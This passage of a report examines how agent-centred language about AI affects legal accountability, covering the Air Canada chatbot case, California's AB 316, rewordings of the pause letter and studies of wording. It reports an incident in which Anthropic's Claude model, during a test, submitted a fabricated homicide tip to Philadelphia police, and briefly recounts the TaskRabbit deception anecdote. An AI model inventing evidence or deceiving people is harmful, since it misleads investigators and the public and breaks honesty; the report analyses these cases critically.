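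As Rivers reports it, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This looks like an attempt to shift accountability, but the argument would also have excused the airline for a human employee's mistake. The words "in effect" show that the separate legal entity was Rivers's description of where the argument led.

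Later accounts left out this distinction, and as with the TaskRabbit test, the version that spread was more dramatic than the original. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a second Californian analysis of the same bill, quotes a BBC article in which the airline itself "said" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Air Canada's choice of words was also odd for a company trying to avoid liability. LaCroix and colleagues warn about the everyday and technical senses of "agent", but in law the word has a third sense, someone who acts on another's behalf. The person or company being represented is generally liable for harm that an agent causes while acting within the scope of the job. A company that calls its chatbot an agent may therefore be increasing its own legal responsibility.

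### California's law on the defence

The bill that both committees were discussing, California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, is now law. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that is alleged to have harmed someone may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

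The Assembly committee stated the principle that "AI are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". But the committee also uses a lot of agent-centred language in its own analysis. It describes AI that undermines human control "through deceptive or manipulative behavior" and, as an example, retells the TaskRabbit story from Harari's book *Nexus*, again leaving out the researchers. It also warns that AI could reach general intelligence this decade.

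The committee repeated one of the most misleading anecdotes about machine agency and took the prospect of losing control seriously, but still concluded that "humans are on the hook for harms they cause". This counts against the critics' argument that such wording lets companies escape responsibility. The full Assembly passed an early version of the bill by 70 votes to 1.

The law may not change much in practice. The Assembly committee called the defence "theoretical", and wrote that nobody appeared to have used it in California and that it would probably have failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. Legislators barred the defence before it was known to have worked for anyone, which suggests either that the critics' warnings had reached them or that the danger was never very great.

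A late amendment also left part of the responsibility gap open. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate clarified on 2 September that defendants can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far other people or organisations were at fault.

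A company therefore can't argue in a Californian court that its AI acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. According to an analysis the Assembly committee quoted in May, before the amendment, the bill was meant to rule out this second argument. How far companies can still use it will depend on what judges expect a developer to foresee.

The open letters might count against the companies. A company whose head signed the extinction statement could hardly claim that it didn't know its technology was dangerous. But a court might give the statement little weight, because giving a general warning is not the same as foreseeing a particular accident.

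Legal personhood for AI would do much more than agent-centred wording to help companies escape responsibility. If an AI system could own property and be sued in its own name, its maker might leave the system with the debts. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that this could let those who profit from AI avoid liability for it. The Future of Life Institute also opposes personhood. Agent-centred language might still make the idea easier to accept over many years, since people used to hearing about digital minds may find it natural to give them legal rights and duties. None of the experiments lasted nearly long enough to test this.

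### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about killings. Claude filled in a form there with a claim that it might have information about a case.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more of the message. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, and published its report two days later.

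Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude as at fault. One of the report's four categories is Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", though they forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic describes most of the incidents in the report as "persistence" in the face of a restriction, but in this case there was no restriction on forms to work around.

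It is fair to expect a person to know, without being told, not to invent evidence about a murder. With a product, it seems more natural to ask why the company let it act on strangers' websites without forbidding this. Anthropic's phrase directs attention to the model's conduct and makes the admission about its instructions easier to miss. Of these cases, this is probably the best example of what the critics object to.

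Most of the headlines made the AI model the grammatical subject. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also name its maker. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) names no company, although Police1 and Fortune both took their stories from the Associated Press. None of these headlines describes Anthropic as sending the tip. If a bank's software sent customers the wrong statements, a newspaper would probably write that the bank had sent them.

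The police described the systems as submitting false information, but still held the companies responsible for preventing it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and said that "technology companies" must stop "their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement".

| Who described it | Who submitted the tip | Who should have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
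| Anthropic | Claude | Claude "should not have" done it, but Anthropic is changing its training |
| Fortune and The Straits Times (headlines) | Anthropic's model | Not mentioned |
| Police1 (headline) | An "AI model" | Not mentioned |
| Philadelphia police | Companies' "systems" | "Technology companies" |

Anthropic treated the problem as its own to fix, regardless of its wording. It informed the agencies affected, briefed the White House and began changing how it trains its models. But this was an easy case, because the tip did no known damage, no victim was seeking compensation, and the company had already identified itself as the source. A company facing a large claim for damages would have more reason to insist that its model had acted alone.

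### Escapes that leave no ruling

Companies can avoid responsibility for a chatbot without claiming that it is an agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues think Air Canada would probably have escaped liability with a disclaimer that its chatbot might be wrong. They also describe a customer who manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer, which plainly did not express its intentions, and the firm that designed the chatbot accepted responsibility for the flaw.

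Rulings and official statements also rarely record people who gave up. Moffatt was unusually persistent for someone claiming $880. A passenger who accepted that "the computer got it wrong" and paid the full fare would not appear in any tribunal's records, or in a committee's search for companies that had used the defence successfully. These cases therefore can't show whether agent-centred language discourages people from complaining. To test that, researchers would have to find customers with similar losses and ask why some never pursued the company.

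In both Moffatt's case and the Philadelphia one, a single company was easy to identify, but that will not always be so. One firm may release a model that anyone can download, a second may modify it, and a third may use it to deal with the public. AB 316 covers all three, but it lets each offer evidence that the others were at fault. A victim could spend years finding out which firm should pay, even if everyone agreed that the model was only a tool.

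## Rewriting the disputed sentence without agent-centred language

Rewording the pause letter's sentence about nonhuman minds and seeing which claims are left is one way to find out how much of the letter's warning depends on its wording. Hou and colleagues developed a method for this kind of rewriting when they prepared the texts for their experiment. Readers in the experiment mostly gave similar answers whichever version they had read.

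### The two edits

The first edit replaces a verb that people strongly associate with human activity. "The model thinks about the problem" becomes "the model processes the problem", and "the model answers" becomes "the model outputs an answer". The second edit presents the AI as something people use instead of something that acts, so "the model performs a task" becomes "the model is used to perform a task". Hou and colleagues often made both edits to the same phrase, trying to preserve its meaning and keep the text readable.

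The second edit doesn't always bring back a human actor. "The model is used to perform a task" implies a user but doesn't name one. In their plain text on recommendation systems, the researchers did name the user, writing that "companies use" the systems to make predictions and to influence what people buy. Their plain text on language models changed the models' "runaway success" to "the runaway success achieved with the models", which still doesn't identify who achieved it. A critic of the pause letter would want the stricter form of the edit, with a company as the subject of the verb.

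### Three versions of the sentence

The Future of Life Institute asked:

> "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?"

The three versions below are this report's wording, not the Institute's. The first omits "minds" and also "nonhuman", because an AI system is obviously not human.

> Should we develop AI systems that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?

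The rewritten sentence keeps all the claims about what might happen, namely that the systems could exceed us in number and performance and displace workers, irreversibly if that is what "replace" implies. It no longer suggests that the machines have a point of view, and it suggests much less strongly that they have a will of their own. "Outnumber" is also much less menacing because it no longer suggests a rival population. "Outsmart" still suggests some rivalry because it implies an opponent. There is also still some suggestion of succession, because "replace us" could mean that AI systems take humanity's place and not just its jobs.

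The second version also changes "outsmart" and "replace".

> Should we develop AI systems that might eventually outnumber us, outperform us at most tasks, make our skills obsolete and permanently displace us from work?

The rewritten sentence keeps the claims about number, performance, displacement of workers and irreversibility, though it needs the word "permanently", which the Institute didn't use, to express irreversibility. It no longer suggests rivalry or succession. AI systems are still the subject of the verbs, but none of the verbs requires a subject with a will.

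This version is narrower than the original because "displace us from work" covers only lost jobs. A writer who meant the end of humanity could write "cause our extinction" instead, which is no more anthropomorphic, since an asteroid could also cause our extinction.

Replacing "outsmart" with "outperform" loses meaning that is harder to restore. A calculator outperforms people at arithmetic, but it doesn't get around their attempts to stop it. To keep that part of the warning, a writer would have to add something like "in ways that we might be unable to stop". The added words describe what people might fail to do, as the Institute did when it wrote that no one can "reliably control" these systems.

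The third version makes companies the actors.

> Should we let companies develop AI systems, run more of them than there are people, use them to outperform us at most tasks and make our skills obsolete, and eventually replace us with them permanently?

The rewritten sentence can use "replace" again, because companies routinely replace people with machines, and the word suggests a rival only when the machines are its subject. The sentence still covers number, performance and the displacement of workers, but as things that companies do. It is also clearer who "we" are, because voters and legislators can allow or forbid companies to do these things. They could intervene at several points, for example by allowing companies to develop the systems but restricting how employers use them.

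The rewrite keeps irreversibility only as an assertion. One would expect a company that chose to replace its staff to be able to hire them back, so the writer now has to explain why it couldn't. The rewrite also removes the ideas of rivalry between humans and machines, succession by another species, and a machine with a will of its own, along with any possibility that the systems will do something their owners didn't intend.

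### What critics and defenders can take from the versions

Critics can say that the warning can be stated without referring to minds. The first version has fourteen words, like the original, and makes the same claims about what AI systems might do. The Institute therefore can't defend "nonhuman minds" by saying that it was shorter or that a plainer term would have weakened the argument. The second version supports the critics' case less, because it loses the claim about getting around human resistance unless the writer adds a clause.

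Defenders can argue that a version in which only companies act can't describe behaviour that nobody chose. If the false murder tip in Philadelphia were reported as "Anthropic sent the police a false tip", most readers would assume that an employee had written the tip or that somebody had pressed the wrong button. They would not learn that a model had made up a witness's account that nobody at the company had asked for. Such wording encourages what Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism, because readers will expect the software to do only what its operators set it to do.

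Hou and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in their questionnaire. One of its statements about loss of control was that AI systems may increasingly "act in ways that are not fully understood by anyone". That possibility is difficult to ask about in a sentence whose subject is a company.

Describing an AI system as an actor doesn't excuse the company, as the Air Canada ruling showed. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which defends calling some systems agents, points out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when their employees cause harm. A writer can name both actors: "Anthropic let its model submit forms on strangers' websites, and the model made up a tip about a murder." Readers need both facts to understand what went wrong, so this is better than a sentence about only a rogue model or only a careless company.

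The pause letter's question also has two actors, but the first is "we", where the writers could have named the companies.

### Calling AI a tool

Lanier and other critics would rather call AI a tool than a creature. Poudyal's *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) provides some evidence that this change isn't enough. It covers the titles and abstracts of 366 academic papers on generative AI in higher education, published between November 2022 and August 2026. Poudyal sorted the papers by how they mainly presented AI and counted how often a term for AI came shortly before an action verb, as in "the AI generates feedback".

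| How the paper mainly presents AI | Papers | Action verbs with AI as the actor, per 100 papers | Abstract nouns about responsibility, per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | 146 | 119.2 | 2.42 |
| A stand-in that does the student's work | 46 | 89.1 | 3.59 |
| A conversation partner | 48 | 87.5 | 2.73 |
| Part of an institution's infrastructure | 126 | 75.4 | 3.98 |

Papers that called AI a tool had the most verbs with AI as the actor. Poudyal explains that writers usually describe tools by listing what the tools can do, so a writer who calls AI a tool then makes it the subject of verbs like "create", "support" and "transform". Replacing "mind" with "tool" therefore doesn't by itself put a human actor back in the sentence.

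Removing AI from a sentence doesn't make clear who should act. The papers on infrastructure had the fewest verbs that present AI as an agent, but the most abstract nouns, such as "governance" and "accountability". For example, "Governance is needed" leaves out AI but doesn't identify who should govern.

AI companies hardly appear in any of these papers. Poudyal counted 2,050 mentions of AI and 25 of the companies that provide it. Researchers who study universities have less reason to discuss software companies than to discuss students and teachers, but a ratio of 82 to 1 is still striking. Of 166 statements about what somebody should do or be responsible for, two placed the obligation on a provider and 33 on nobody in particular.

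Defenders of active verbs can also point out that no sentence in the 366 abstracts made AI responsible for anything, even though the scholars often described AI as doing things. The companies went unnoticed because nobody mentioned them, which could have happened just as easily if every verb had had a student as its subject.

The counts are rough. The program searched for listed verbs within a few words of an actor's name, so it missed pronouns and could misread negatives, and Poudyal classified the papers without a second coder. The groups may also differ because of their subjects, since a paper on university policy has less reason to describe what a chatbot does. Even rough counts show that writers can call something a "tool" and still describe it as the actor.

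### Advice to writers and its costs

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Emily Bender and Nanna Inie recommend describing AI systems by what people use them for. They suggest asking who is using a model and what they are using it to do. They also prefer to say that a model is "good for" something rather than "good at" it, because "good at" implies that the model has skills.

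Inie, Bender and Peter Zukerman have published a longer list of substitutions and advise writers to "locate agency with people". Glessmer (2026) summarises the list in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, a post on a blog about university teaching. *AnthroScore* (2024), a paper on measuring anthropomorphism in text, gives similar advice about verbs. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, recommends in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) that laws use "decide" only for people and institutions and name the company responsible at each stage.

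Some of the suggested replacements restore a human actor and some don't.

| Instead of | Write | Source | Person or company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" | Glessmer | The students |
| "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" | Glessmer | None |
| "the model struggles" | "the model's performance is poor" | *AnthroScore* | None |
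| "ChatGPT performs at a human level" on a test | "We observe that the outputs of ChatGPT reach a score similar to" people's | Freire and colleagues | The researchers |
| "AI verifies identity" | A named contractor uses a face-matching program that a named developer trained | Brookings | The contractor and the developer |

The replacement for "consumes data" removes a biological metaphor but hides the company that took the data, which is what Lanier and many artists complain about. Freire and colleagues point out a similar problem with changing "learned" to "was trained", since both expressions can leave out the developers and their choices. A writer who wants to hold companies to account should check that the new sentence names the company as well as removing the old verb.

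The advice also conflicts. Poudyal warns against sentences like "The students used ChatGPT," because a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT corrected the students' commas or wrote their essays. Poudyal would keep the active verb, state what the system did, and add who decides whether its output is acceptable. This seems the better rule for a warning about AI, which is usually about what the system does.

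Naming people tends to make sentences longer. Freire and colleagues' full example grows from nine words to eighteen. Hou and colleagues' sample passage on recommendation systems grew from 51 words to 67 when they named the companies, while their passage on language models, in which they named no company, shrank from 54 to 50. The third version of the letter's question has 35 words, two and a half times as many as the original, and few people would remember it.

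The loss of clarity is harder to measure. Bender and Inie concede that rephrasing "might feel awkward at first" and that technical descriptions often mean little to the average user. They still think writers should find clear alternatives, and they expect odd phrases to become normal with use.

An easier option is to keep the familiar word and explain it. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) divides descriptions of language models into plain, ambiguous and explicitly anthropomorphic ones, and allows the ambiguous ones if the writer explains them well enough for a non-expert. Freire and colleagues similarly accept mental terms as shorthand when their scope is explicit. They also propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have given it, with some freedom in how.

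The right balance between precision and length depends on the document. A law that regulates identity checks must name the contractor and the developer, because a court may have to decide which of them is liable. An open letter has to be short enough for people to read and sign, but the Future of Life Institute could have written "AI systems" instead of "nonhuman minds" and added one sentence explaining that "outsmart" did not imply feelings or malice.
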